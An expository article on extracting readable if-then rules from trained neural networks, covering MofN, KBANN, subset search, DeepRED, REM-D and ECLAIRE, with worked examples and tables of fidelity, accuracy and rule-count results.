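# Extracting symbolic rules from neural networks by merging and refining them

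## What an extracted rule is and how it is judged

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network, or part of one, into if-then statements that a person can read. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) defined the task as producing, from a network and its training data, a description that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior", and later writers adopted this definition. The two requirements conflict because a description short enough to read usually omits some of what the network does. Researchers have worked on the problem since 1988. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers on it in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* and found that most of the methods suit networks with few layers.

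People extract rules partly to check a model before they trust it. In 1994 Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, trained a small network to separate benign from malignant breast tumours and extracted a rule that classifies a tumour as malignant when two conditions both hold. One condition requires at least three of six findings, including a thickness score above 6 and a nuclei score above 8. The rules classified 95.2% of the test cases correctly, compared with 95.8% for the network. A pathologist can object to one of those cut-offs, which is hard to do with a list of weights. Rules also help with debugging, since a condition that should not affect the decision points to a fault in the data or in the choice of inputs. Sometimes a trained network also contains knowledge that the experts lacked. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined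 Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, built networks from incomplete expert rules in molecular biology, trained them on examples and extracted corrected rules.

### Units, weights and layers

A feedforward network consists of units in layers. A unit is one artificial neuron: it computes a single number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. The input layer simply holds the data. Each unit in a later layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant of its own (the bias) and passes the total through an activation function f:

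activation = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

The results feed into the next layer, and so on to the output layer. A network that sorts cases into several classes typically has one output unit per class, and it predicts the class whose unit has the highest activation. The layers between input and output are hidden layers, and the number of units in a layer is its width.

Training sets the weights and biases. A program runs labelled examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds the network may classify very well, but nobody has chosen what any hidden unit responds to. Craven gives several reasons why the trained network is hard to interpret. Even a typical network in 1996 had hundreds or thousands of weights. The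 effect of one input can depend on the values of the others. A concept that is meaningful to people often corresponds to a pattern across many hidden units, each of which contributes to several such patterns.

Many extraction methods begin by treating units as threshold units, which have activation 1 when their weighted sum of inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. (A threshold of 1.5 is equivalent to a bias of −1.5 and a threshold of zero.) Units in real networks usually follow a smoother curve, such as the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Towell and Shavlik assumed that trained units have activations close to 0 or 1, so they can be treated as threshold units. Alexander and Mozer point out that this assumption can fail, because a unit with small weights operates in the middle of the curve, where its activation is not close to 0 or 1.

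### One unit, written as rules

Take a threshold unit with three binary inputs, A, B and C. Each has weight 1, and the threshold is 1.5.

| A | B | C | Weighted sum | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | off |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | off |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | on |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | off |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | on |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | on |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | on |

One rule for this unit is "if A and B, then on". It is correct because A and B together contribute 2, which exceeds 1.5 whatever the value of C. It is also as general as it can be: without B, the condition would admit the case in which A alone is 1, where the sum is too small. The same argument works for A with C and for B with C, so the unit is on exactly when

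(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C).

Each bracket is a conjunction, an expression that is true when all its parts are true. The "or" makes the whole a disjunction, which is true when at least one part is true. A shorter way to write this is "at least 2 of {A, B, C}". This is an M-of-N condition, which holds when at least M of N listed items are true. It is equivalent to "and" when M equals N and to "or" when M equals 1.

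M-of-N conditions suit neural networks because a threshold unit with equal weights is itself an M-of-N condition. To represent "at least n of these items", with no negated items, Alexander and Mozer set every weight to some positive number p and the bias to (0.5 − n)p. With p = 1 and n = 2, the bias is −1.5, which gives the unit in the table. M-of-N conditions also shorten rules, and the saving grows quickly. A 2-of-3 condition replaces three conjunctions, and a 5-of-10 condition replaces 252.

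A rule is an "if condition, then conclusion" statement about inputs, hidden units or outputs. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, writes rules about a whole network N as φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), meaning that whenever the input x satisfies the condition φ, the output N(x) satisfies the conclusion ψ. Such a rule does not apply to inputs that fail the condition, so it can be correct and still cover very few inputs. For Wurm, an ideal set of rules is always correct, determines the output for every input, is small, and can be extracted by an efficient algorithm. Wurm proved that deciding whether a rule holds on every input is co-NP-complete for a common type of network, so no known procedure is fast in all cases. In practice, researchers mostly test rules on a sample of inputs.

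A method's pattern language is the set of expressions it can use to write rules. The unit above takes three rules if the language has only conjunctions, but just one if it has M-of-N conditions. For numerical inputs, a language may allow intervals ("x₁ between 1 and 2") or weighted inequalities. A weighted inequality can describe any threshold unit exactly, but for the unit above it would be "A + B + C > 1.5", which only restates the unit, so a richer language is not always better. Towell and Shavlik accept that extracted rules will differ from the network somewhere unless they copy a unit outright.

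### What the rules are about, and what methods do to them

Some rules relate the inputs directly to the output, while others relate one layer to another. Craven illustrates the difference with a network of five inputs and three hidden units. The rules between its layers are that the output is on if any hidden unit is on, h₁ is on if x₁ and x₂ are true, h₂ is on if x₂, x₃ and x₄ are true, and h₃ is on if x₅ is true. Substitution rewrites a rule about hidden units as rules about an earlier layer or the inputs. In this example, it gives the rule that the output is on if (x₁ and x₂) or (x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or x₅.

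Alexander and Mozer found a similar case in a trained network. The network had to recognise figures with exactly two of six features, such as a round head, a red jacket or a smile. One hidden unit computed "at least 2 of the six" and another "at least 3", and the output was on when the first unit was on and the second was off. Both the network and the rules classified all 432 test cases correctly. Expressing those three short rules as conjunctions over the six features takes fifteen rules with six conditions each, and in larger networks the number of rules can grow enormously.

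A description of a single unit is a different kind of statement, which specifies what makes that unit active. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example that contains both kinds. The NeSyFOLD system uses a threshold to classify each hidden detector in an image classifier as "active" or "inactive", then learns rules over these values. One rule classifies an image as a bedroom if the network detects a bed and a pillow but no sink. The rule relates hidden detectors to the output, while "bed" and "pillow" describe individual detectors. If the detector labelled "pillow" actually responded to any white cloth, the rule would still match the network, but a reader would be misled about what the detector responds to.

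Besides substitution, two operations recur throughout the field. Merging replaces two or more rules, or groups of weights, with one that covers them. For example, Towell and Shavlik rewrite four conjunctions about the items B, C, D and not-E as "if 3 of {B, C, D, not-E} then A". Refinement changes a rule or rule set step by step so that it scores better. For the 2-of-3 unit, one might begin with "if A, then on", which is wrong in one of the four cases it covers. Adding B removes the error, but the rule then covers only two cases.

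### Looking inside the network or not

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, introduced the classification that most later reviews follow. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list its five dimensions as the form of the rules, how much a method uses the network's internals, its dependence on a particular architecture or way of training, the quality of the rules, and how much computation the algorithm needs. The second dimension has remained the most widely used.

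A decompositional method uses the network's weights or hidden activations. In the classic version, it finds rules for each hidden and output unit and then combines them, as in Craven's five-input example. A black-box (or "pedagogical") method uses only the network's inputs and outputs. One example is Craven's own algorithm, TREPAN, which runs chosen inputs through the network, records the outputs and grows a decision tree, a branching series of tests, that reproduces them. TREPAN therefore also works on other classifiers, but it doesn't show what the hidden units do. Mixed (or "eclectic") methods examine the inside of the network but produce rules that relate inputs directly to outputs.

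The borders between these categories are not sharp. Validity interval analysis, which Sebastian Thrun published in 1995, tests a proposed rule by calculating which ranges of activation are possible in each layer if the rule's condition holds. This calculation needs the network's weights, but Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, lists the method as black-box, presumably because its rules mention only inputs and outputs. Authors also use the word "local" differently. Craven uses it for extracting rules unit by unit, whereas recent authors use it for explaining a single case.

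### Fidelity, accuracy and size

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the rules give the same answer as the network. Accuracy is the share of cases in which an answer is correct, whether or not it matches the network's. Suppose a network and a set of rules both classify the following ten cases.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
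| Network | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Rules | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

The network is wrong in cases 5 and 10, so its accuracy is 80%. The rules are wrong only in case 1, so their accuracy is 90%. But they disagree with the network in cases 1, 5 and 10, so their fidelity is 70%. The rules classify better than the network but describe it rather poorly. Raising their fidelity to 100% would mean copying the network's two mistakes, which would lower their accuracy to 80%. In *NN2Rules* (2022), the full list of rules matches the network on every input by construction, so it has the same accuracy as the network.

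Zhou concludes from this conflict that researchers had confused two goals. Those who use the network only to get an accurate, readable classifier should ignore fidelity. If they want to know how the network works, they should ignore accuracy instead, and should not be pleased when the rules outperform the network, because the rules then no longer describe it. This seems right, and it makes fidelity the first figure to check when trying to understand a network, though matching the network's answers does not prove that the rules capture how it reached them.

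High fidelity is of little use if nobody can read the rules, so authors also report the number of rules and their length, usually as the average number of conditions per rule. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), for example, reports accuracy, fidelity, running time, the number of clauses and their average length. Fidelity is easier to interpret alongside the number and length of the rules. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compares a new method with an older one, LogicXGNN, on networks that classify the nodes of a graph. On the Cora dataset, the new method reached 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, while LogicXGNN reached 78.6% with 318. On an artificial dataset, both reached 100% fidelity, but the new method needed six rules and LogicXGNN needed four.

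Counts are harder to compare when the pattern languages differ. The same 2-of-3 unit becomes three rules of two conditions each in one language and a single rule with three listed items in another.

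## MofN: rules from grouped weights in small networks

Towell and Shavlik designed MofN, a method based on M-of-N conditions, for small networks whose hidden units have names before training. The names come from expert rules, which may be incomplete or wrong. A program called KBANN turns these rules into a network, ordinary training corrects the network on examples, and MofN turns the trained network back into rules that use the experts' terms.

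### From expert rules to a network

Towell and Shavlik illustrate KBANN with four rules. A is true if B and C are true. B is true if H is false, or if F is false and G is true. C is true if I and J are true. KBANN creates a unit for each letter and two extra units for the two ways of establishing B. It then gives a large weight to every link that a rule calls for, positive if the item must be true and negative if it must be false. The threshold depends on how many items the rule needs, as in the 2-of-3 unit described earlier.

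Towell and Shavlik point out in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* that at this stage the network gives exactly the same answers as the rules. KBANN also adds links with small weights between units that no rule connects, so that training can bring in inputs the experts overlooked. Training then adjusts all the weights, so a unit that began as "B" may end up responding to a somewhat different set of inputs, but the extracted rule will still have B as its conclusion.

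### Searching through subsets

Before MofN, the usual way to extract rules from a unit was to look for sets of inputs that are sufficient to turn it on. Saito and Nakano published a method of this kind in 1988, and Fu published another in 1991. To see how it works, take an invented unit with seven binary inputs, a threshold of 7.0 and these weights after training:

| Input | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
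|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The search begins with single inputs, none of which exceeds 7.0. It goes on to pairs and finds three that do: A with B (8.1), A with C (8.0) and B with C (7.9). Among the triples, D and E together with any one of A, B and C are also sufficient. Every larger set that exceeds the threshold contains one of these six, so the search discards it as redundant. The result is six conjunctions:

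(A and B), (A and C), (B and C), (A and D and E), (B and D and E), (C and D and E).

If some inputs have negative weights, the search must also find which of them could pull the sum back below the threshold, and the rule must exclude those inputs.

Seven inputs have 127 non-empty subsets, 20 have more than a million, and 50 have about 10¹⁵. Saito and Nakano therefore allowed at most four conditions per rule, but still extracted more than 400 rules for one output unit in a network with 23 outputs. For comparison, Towell and Shavlik wrote their own version, SUBSET, which limits the number of sets it collects per unit instead of their size. It still produced more than 300 rules on each of two real problems.

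Many of those rules repeated a pattern. In one extracted set, for instance, three rules each named a different pair of the same three intermediate conclusions, so together they formed a 2-of-3 condition. This repetition gave Towell and Shavlik the idea for MofN. If several inputs have nearly the same weight, how many of them are on matters far more than which ones.

### The six steps on one unit

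MofN first groups similar weights. Each weight starts as its own group, and the program repeatedly joins the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. In the invented unit, A and B are 0.1 apart and join. Their average, 4.05, is 0.15 from C, so C joins them. D and E form a second group, and F and G a third. The second step replaces each weight with its group's average:

| Input | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
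|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| After averaging | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After elimination | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | – | – |

The third step removes groups that cannot affect whether the unit turns on. Without F and G, the possible sums are the even numbers from 0 to 16. The highest sum below the threshold of 7.0 is 6, and F and G can add at most 0.4, which is not enough to turn the unit on. MofN therefore drops them without changing the unit's behaviour.

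This step also includes a less strict test. Suppose the threshold were 6.3. When exactly one of A, B and C and exactly one of D and E were on, F and G together would bring the total to 6.4, just above the threshold. This happens for six of the 128 possible input patterns. MofN runs the training examples through the network with the group's contribution set to zero, and still drops the group if no example's result changes. The rules would then be wrong on those six patterns if they occurred in new data.

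Averaging and elimination can change when a unit turns on, so the fourth step retrains the thresholds while holding the weights fixed. It uses a steeper activation function, which pushes activations closer to 0 or 1. In the example, 7.0 can stay as it is, since any threshold between 6 and 8 has the same effect. The fifth step writes the unit as a weighted rule:

on if 4.0 × (number true among A, B, C) + 2.0 × (number true among D, E) > 7.0.

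In the last step, MofN works out which combinations of counts exceed the threshold and removes the numbers where it can. Two rules remain:

- if at least 2 of {A, B, C}, then on
- if at least 1 of {A, B, C}, and D and E, then on.

The MofN rules agree with the original unit on all 128 input patterns, as do the six conjunctions from the subset search. When simplification would turn one weighted rule into more than five, MofN keeps the weighted form, so its output often mixes M-of-N conditions with arithmetic. Towell and Shavlik estimate that MofN's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, whereas the time for a full subset search grows exponentially.

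### Experiments on DNA and on damaged rules

Towell and Shavlik tested the whole procedure on two problems from molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters, short DNA sequences that start the expression of a gene. The other was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps when making a protein and the parts it cuts out. The initial rules came from the biological literature and performed poorly. The promoter rules required an exact match with a standard sequence, so they classified none of the 106 examples as promoters, although half were.

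| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples used | 106 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy of initial rules | 50% | 61% |
| Fidelity of MofN rules | 99% | 93% |
| Fidelity of SUBSET rules | 87% | 86% |
| Number of SUBSET rules | 322 | 364 |
| Conditions in SUBSET rules | 1,582 | 1,072 |

Towell and Shavlik measured accuracy with ten-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times. On promoters, the MofN rules did not differ significantly in accuracy from the networks, and they were significantly more accurate than SUBSET and three methods that learn or revise rules without a network. On splice junctions, MofN did about as well as the networks and the two rule-learning methods that could handle the problem, while SUBSET did much worse.

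MofN produced fewer rules than the experts had supplied, with about the same total number of conditions. For promoters, one run on all the examples started with fourteen rules and extracted nine from a network with about 3,000 links. One initial rule for the region around position −35 required all six bases of the sequence CTTGAC, whereas one extracted rule for that region accepts any three of five listed bases. The extracted rules also omitted the experts' conditions about the twist of the DNA molecule. A method that revises rules directly had dropped those conditions too, which suggests that the data did not support them. However, five of the nine rules kept their numerical weights, and Towell and Shavlik call the set "somewhat murky".

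The overall fidelity figures need some caution because they come from the training examples and because fidelity was much lower where the network was wrong. On the splice-junction data, the MofN rules agreed with the network in 95% of the cases it got right but only 31% of those it got wrong. On the promoter data, they agreed in only 10% of the cases it got wrong. The rules therefore reproduce what the network learned correctly but few of its mistakes, so they are of little help in finding out why it fails.

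The rules can be more accurate than the network on test examples, as they were on splice junctions, although that difference was not statistically significant. Towell and Shavlik attribute such gains to reduced overfitting. A network overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples, and averaging weights and dropping weak groups removes some of those features. The gap between training and test accuracy was smaller for the rules than for the networks, which supports this explanation. The rules had also beaten the networks in earlier tests on promoters, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers changed the training procedure to reduce overfitting.

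Towell and Shavlik also tested two of the artificial "MONK's problems", including the one with exactly two of six features described earlier. Because the correct rules are known, they could deliberately damage them, such as by adding or deleting conditions, and give KBANN the damaged version. They increased the training set until the network and both sets of extracted rules classified all 432 cases correctly. In all but one of the settings they plotted, MofN reached that point with fewer examples than the network. But for seven of the fifteen damaged versions of the exactly-two problem, the network could not learn its training examples, and the extracted rules were rarely right either. A poor set of expert rules can therefore be worse than none, since an ordinary network with random starting weights reliably learned the same problem from 47% of the cases.

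### What the method depends on

MofN assumes that units have activations close to 0 or 1. If A and B in the invented unit were hidden units with activations of 0.8, they would contribute 6.4 between them, below the threshold of 7.0. The rule "at least 2 of {A, B, C}" would still count both as "on" and give the wrong answer. Such errors can accumulate from one layer to the next. Towell and Shavlik consider the assumption mild because a steeper activation function makes it nearly true, but a network that someone else has trained may not have one.

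The weights must also form clusters. Seven weights spaced 0.3 apart would stay in seven groups, and the fifth step would only copy the unit. Weights in KBANN networks tend to cluster loosely after training, presumably because the links that come from rules start with similar large weights. Networks with random starting weights don't start with this similarity, and Towell and Shavlik state that such networks violate the method's assumptions.

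Finally, the units must keep the meaning that the expert rules gave them. If training turns the unit called "minus35" into a detector of something else, the extracted rule is mislabeled, like the "pillow" detector that responds to any white cloth. Towell and Shavlik found that meanings usually stayed stable. They expected large shifts when the expert rules lack a term that the problem requires, because the network then adapts an existing unit to represent it. Thrun objected more broadly that in most trained networks, information is spread over many hidden units, and a single unit does not represent a clear logical concept. Requiring networks to be built with extraction in mind would exclude most of those already in use. Later methods for deep networks, such as DeepRED, REM-D and ECLAIRE, do not start from expert rules.

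The choice of test problems also favoured MofN. A promoter works if enough chemical bonds form between the DNA and a protein, and no single bond is essential, so this requirement is already close to an M-of-N condition. Towell and Shavlik acknowledge this and call for tests on other kinds of data. M-of-N conditions can also be used for networks that were not built from expert rules, as ExplaiNN does in its rules between layers.

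### Templates, split units and retraining

Alexander and Mozer's method extracts M-of-N rules without clustering weights or consulting training examples. It compares a unit's weights with templates, the patterns of weights that an ideal M-of-N unit would have. The number of possible templates makes this difficult. If a rule may include each input, negate it or leave it out, there are 393,660 M-of-N expressions for ten inputs and more than 46 billion for twenty.

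Almost all of the possible templates are unnecessary. The best three inputs for a three-input rule are those with the largest absolute weights, and an input with a negative weight enters the rule in negated form. So each choice of M and N needs at most one template. The sign of the unit's bias eliminates about half of these choices, which leaves 30 templates for ten inputs and 110 for twenty. This shortcut requires inputs coded as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1.

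Each template has N weights of size p, zeros elsewhere, and a bias of cp, where c = 1 + N − 2M. The value of p that brings the template closest to the unit is

p = (S + cb) / (N + c²),

where S is the sum of the sizes of the N selected weights and b is the unit's actual bias. The method calculates p for every template and chooses the one at the smallest distance from the real weights. A small p is a warning that the unit may operate in the middle of its activation curve. On the promoter problem, Alexander and Mozer obtained a single rule that asks for at least five matches with one pattern of bases. It classified 87.6% of the test cases correctly, compared with 94.2% for their network and the 93–96% that they cite for Towell and Shavlik. The loss of accuracy is considerable, but a biologist can check one rule much more easily than nine with numerical weights.

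Units with many inputs remain a problem for methods that list input patterns. In *NeuroRule*, Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995) first prune the network by deleting links as long as it stays accurate enough. They then group each hidden unit's activations into a few typical values. In one example with artificial data about people's age and salary, pruning left three hidden units and 17 links. The units had three, two and three typical values, so there were 18 combinations to check. The resulting four rules, plus a default, were equivalent to the formula that generated the data, whereas a decision-tree program produced 18 rules. A unit may take values such as −1, 0.24 and 1, so this procedure doesn't need the near-binary activations that MofN assumes.

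Even after pruning, a hidden unit may have too many inputs to list the patterns that lead to each of its values. *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting* (Setiono, 1997) treats such a unit as a small classification problem. A new subnetwork receives the same inputs and has one output for each typical value of the unit. The program trains and prunes the subnetwork's hidden layer, and if any of the new hidden units still has too many inputs, it splits that unit in the same way. Lu and colleagues report that most of their problems did not require splitting, but that a genetic problem with 60 attributes did. Splitting requires additional training, and because the new hidden units have no names, substitution must remove them from the final rules.

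All these methods extract rules after training. McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing*, instead extract rules during training and put them back into the network. Their network, RuleNet, learns to rewrite strings of four symbols. Under a typical rule, if the first symbol belongs to one category and the third to another, the network should swap the first two symbols, replace the third with "a" and copy the fourth. Training starts with room for one rule. After 500 to 5,000 passes through the examples, the program replaces the weights with the nearest template, which can be read as a rule. It then makes room for another rule and resumes training, repeating these steps until the rules account for every training example.

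In one run, RuleNet had two rules covering 24.5% of the examples after 8,000 passes, three covering 52% after 12,000, and five covering all of them after 20,000. These five were the rules that had generated the data. On four such problems, McMillan and colleagues trained RuleNet and two other kinds of network on about 5% of the possible strings. All three learned the training examples perfectly, but on new strings RuleNet was right every time and the others at most 35% of the time. The comparison favours RuleNet, since its architecture permits only rules of the type used to create the data. In a test with English sentences, RuleNet had to determine, for example, whether the subject performs the action or undergoes it, and its six rules were right for 84% of 1,307 new sentences.

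*From MLPs to Logic* (Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, 2026) describes a pipeline that covers part of the same loop. It fits a decision tree to a trained network's answers, converts the tree into rules and builds a new network that computes those rules. Unlike MofN, the extraction is black-box because it uses only the original network's answers. The new network makes it easy to remove a rule and measure the effect. On a breast cancer dataset, where the original network was 94% accurate, the full set of 14 rules reached 89%, and removing one particular rule reduced that to 36%. The rules were then ranked by Shapley value, a game-theoretic measure of each rule's average contribution across all combinations of the others. The best four rules alone reached 92%. On a diabetes dataset, eight of 31 rules reached 73%, compared with 72% for the full set and 77% for the original network.

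Alsowail and colleagues describe the rebuilt network as differentiable, which would normally mean that further training could improve it, but they keep the rules fixed and report no retraining. Their code compares a measurement with a cut-off and returns either 0 or 1. A small change in the cut-off usually doesn't change the output, so gradient-based training could not adjust the cut-off without a smoother comparison.

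## DeepRED, REM-D and ECLAIRE: merging rules across the layers of a deep network

Most deep networks have several hidden layers, and nobody names their units before training. Zilke designed DeepRED for such networks in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*. DeepRED needs only a trained network and a set of examples, and it finds rules by learning decision trees instead of grouping weights. It extends CRED, which Sato and Tsukimoto published in 2001 for networks with one hidden layer.

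### Trees from one layer to the next

DeepRED first runs the examples through the network and records the activation of every unit. It then works backwards from the output. For each class, it passes the activations of the last hidden layer to C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees. C4.5 repeatedly splits the examples by comparing one activation with a cut-off, and each time it chooses the comparison that best separates the cases in which the network predicts the class from the others. Every path through the finished tree that leads to the class becomes a rule, for example:

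if h₁ > 0.5 and h₂ ≤ 0.2 and h₄ > 0.7, then yes.

Each comparison in the condition is a term.

DeepRED then treats each term as its own classification problem. For the term h₁ > 0.5, it labels every example by whether h₁ exceeds 0.5, and C4.5 learns a tree that predicts the label from the previous layer's activations. The terms in that tree become the next classification problems, and the process repeats until the trees use only inputs. If the same term comes up twice, DeepRED reuses the tree. It leaves out units that appear in no tree.

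The result is a chain of rules that describe each layer in terms of the one before it. To obtain rules about the inputs alone, DeepRED starts at the output and replaces the terms about the last hidden layer with conditions on the layer before it, then repeats this layer by layer. After each step it deletes redundant terms and rules that no case can satisfy, such as one that requires both x > 0.7 and x ≤ 0.3. Zilke calls this stage merging because it joins the rules of two layers. The stage works by substitution and usually produces more rules than it started with.

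### How one rule becomes 64

Suppose that C4.5 finds four rules for each of the three terms above. The term h₁ > 0.5 then holds if any one of four conditions on the previous layer holds, and the same goes for the other two terms. After substitution, the condition is

(a₁ or a₂ or a₃ or a₄) and (b₁ or b₂ or b₃ or b₄) and (c₁ or c₂ or c₃ or c₄).

DeepRED's pattern language allows only conjunctions within a rule, so it needs a separate rule for every combination of one a, one b and one c, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules. If each a, b and c contains two terms, each of the 64 rules has six terms. Substituting another layer with four rules per term turns each of those 64 rules into 4⁶ = 4,096 rules, or 262,144 in total. Before substitution, the same information takes at most 109 rules: one for the output, 12 for its three terms and 96 for the 24 terms in those 12 rules.

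Deleting impossible rules helps, but DeepRED still often fails to finish. Zilke tested it on five networks, allowing 10 GB of memory and 24 hours per run. Of 141 runs with different settings, 65 (46%) did not finish, 54 of them because the program ran out of memory during substitution. The most difficult network distinguished handwritten zeros from other digits, using 784 inputs and two hidden layers of ten and five units. In one run on this network, DeepRED extracted 275,104 rules, but the program could not finish calculating their fidelity within the time limit. Removing inputs that the network barely used allowed some previously failed extractions to succeed.

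In *REM*, Shams, Dimanov and colleagues worked on clinical data and wanted to combine rules from deep networks with rules from other kinds of model. Their version of DeepRED, called REM-D, replaces C4.5 with its faster successor, C5.0, and saves memory by substituting each set of rules as soon as it has extracted them. But REM-D still finds separate rules for each term and must then combine them, so the multiplication remains. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) report in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* that the running time of both DeepRED and REM-D grows exponentially.

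### Replacing the whole condition at once

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed ECLAIRE to avoid this multiplication. It works as follows:

1. Run the examples through the network, recording the activations in every hidden layer and the class that the network predicts.
2. For one hidden layer, learn a tree that predicts the network's answer directly from that layer's activations, and turn the tree into rules.
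3. Take one of these rules and mark each example by whether the whole condition holds.
4. Learn a second tree that predicts this mark from the inputs, and keep the paths that lead to "true".
5. Give each of these paths the conclusion of the original rule, and add the resulting rules to the final set.

ECLAIRE repeats steps 3 to 5 for every rule from the layer, and steps 2 to 5 for every hidden layer. To classify a new case, it takes a majority vote among the final rules whose conditions hold. If no rule's conditions hold, it predicts a default class.

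In the example, the program determines only when all three terms hold together. If the second tree has four paths leading to "true", it gives four rules instead of 64. Another rule whose condition takes five paths adds five more, so the counts add up instead of multiplying.

ECLAIRE can also process the hidden layers independently, and therefore in parallel, whereas DeepRED and REM-D must process them in order. Every final rule comes from two approximations, one from the hidden layer to the answer and one from the inputs to the condition, however deep the network is. In DeepRED, each additional layer adds another approximation, and the errors can accumulate. However, ECLAIRE does not describe how one hidden layer depends on the previous one.

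### The running-time theorem

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proved that ECLAIRE's running time grows no faster than

d × N^max(3, a + 1) × m^b.

Here d is the number of hidden layers, N is the number of examples, and m is the largest number of activations in any layer, including the inputs. The theorem assumes that the running time of the tree-learning program grows as N^a × m^b. For C5.0, a is 2 and b is 1, so the bound becomes d × N³ × m. Doubling d or m doubles this bound, and doubling N multiplies it by eight.

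The proof uses the fact that each leaf must contain at least one example, so a tree learned from N examples has at most N leaves and N − 1 splits. A hidden layer therefore gives at most N rules, each with at most N − 1 terms. Checking all the rules on all the examples takes fewer than N³ comparisons. Learning a second tree for each rule takes up to N times as long as learning one tree, which gives the exponent a + 1. Multiplying the total for one layer by d gives the bound.

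This guarantee limits running time but does little to ensure readability. The same argument allows N rules per layer and up to N input rules for each of them, far more than anyone could read.

### The 2021 experiments

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with REM-D, with a version of DeepRED that uses C5.0, and with a black-box baseline, a single C5.0 tree that predicts the network's answers from the inputs. They averaged each result over five splits of the data, ran everything on a laptop and stopped any run that took more than six hours. For each method they tried several values for the minimum number of examples that C5.0 needs before it splits a group, and reported the results for whichever value did best on the test data. This probably makes all the figures somewhat too favourable.

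The table gives the fidelity on five of their six tasks, with the average number of rules in brackets.

| Task | Black-box C5.0 | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0% (1) | 88.1% (9,150) | 88.2% (3,337) | 91.4% (87) |
| Breast cancer type | 93.0% (22) | 92.3% (4,141) | 92.3% (1,573) | 94.7% (48) |
| MAGIC | 85.4% (58) | 81.0% (5,143) | 81.1% (3,617) | 87.4% (396) |
| MiniBooNE | 94.1% (151) | 86.4% (263) | 87.3% (1,183) | 94.6% (1,485) |
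| Letters | 60.3% (468) | 4.1% (16,203) | 4.0% (13,144) | 55.7% (1,219) |

The XOR data consist of 1,000 artificial cases with ten features, each a random number between 0 and 1. The correct answer is 1 if exactly one of the first two features is above 0.5, and the other eight are irrelevant. This is hard for a program that chooses one split at a time, because splitting on either of the two features alone leaves about as many 1s as 0s on both sides. C5.0 found no useful split and produced only a default rule.

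ECLAIRE did much better, using a network with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units. It took about four seconds, compared with about two minutes for REM-D and six and a half minutes for DeepRED. Its rules seldom mentioned the eight irrelevant features, while many of the older methods' rules relied on them. But its 87 rules, with an average of three terms each, are still longer than necessary, since four rules with two terms each would describe the correct answer exactly.

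MAGIC and MiniBooNE are tasks from particle physics. MAGIC has about 19,000 cases, and the task is to tell whether a signal comes from a gamma ray or from background radiation. MiniBooNE has about 130,000 cases, and its network has five hidden layers. On MiniBooNE, ECLAIRE beats the black-box baseline by only half a percentage point, not much more than the typical variation between splits. It used ten times as many rules as the baseline and took 49 minutes instead of a minute and a half. The researchers had to stop tree growth very early for DeepRED and REM-D to finish at all, which explains the low fidelity of both methods on this task.

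The Letters task is to identify one of 26 capital letters from 16 measurements of its image. The baseline beat ECLAIRE on this task, and DeepRED and REM-D did no better than guessing. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the number of classes is the problem. With 26 letters, the condition of an intermediate rule holds for only a small share of the examples, and decision trees tend to do badly when one of two classes is rare. When the researchers added the inputs as if they were another hidden layer, ECLAIRE's fidelity rose to 64.7%, above the baseline, with 1,842 rules.

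### What the hidden layers contribute

DeepRED and ECLAIRE are both based on the assumption that hidden layers contain useful information that a black-box method would miss. The clearest support comes from one of Zilke's tests, which used a network built by hand to determine whether an odd number of eight binary inputs are 1. Its early layers compute whether exactly one input in each pair is 1, and later layers combine the results in the same way. From 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED extracted rules that matched the network on all the others. The black-box baseline, a C4.5 tree trained on the network's outputs, did no better than guessing.

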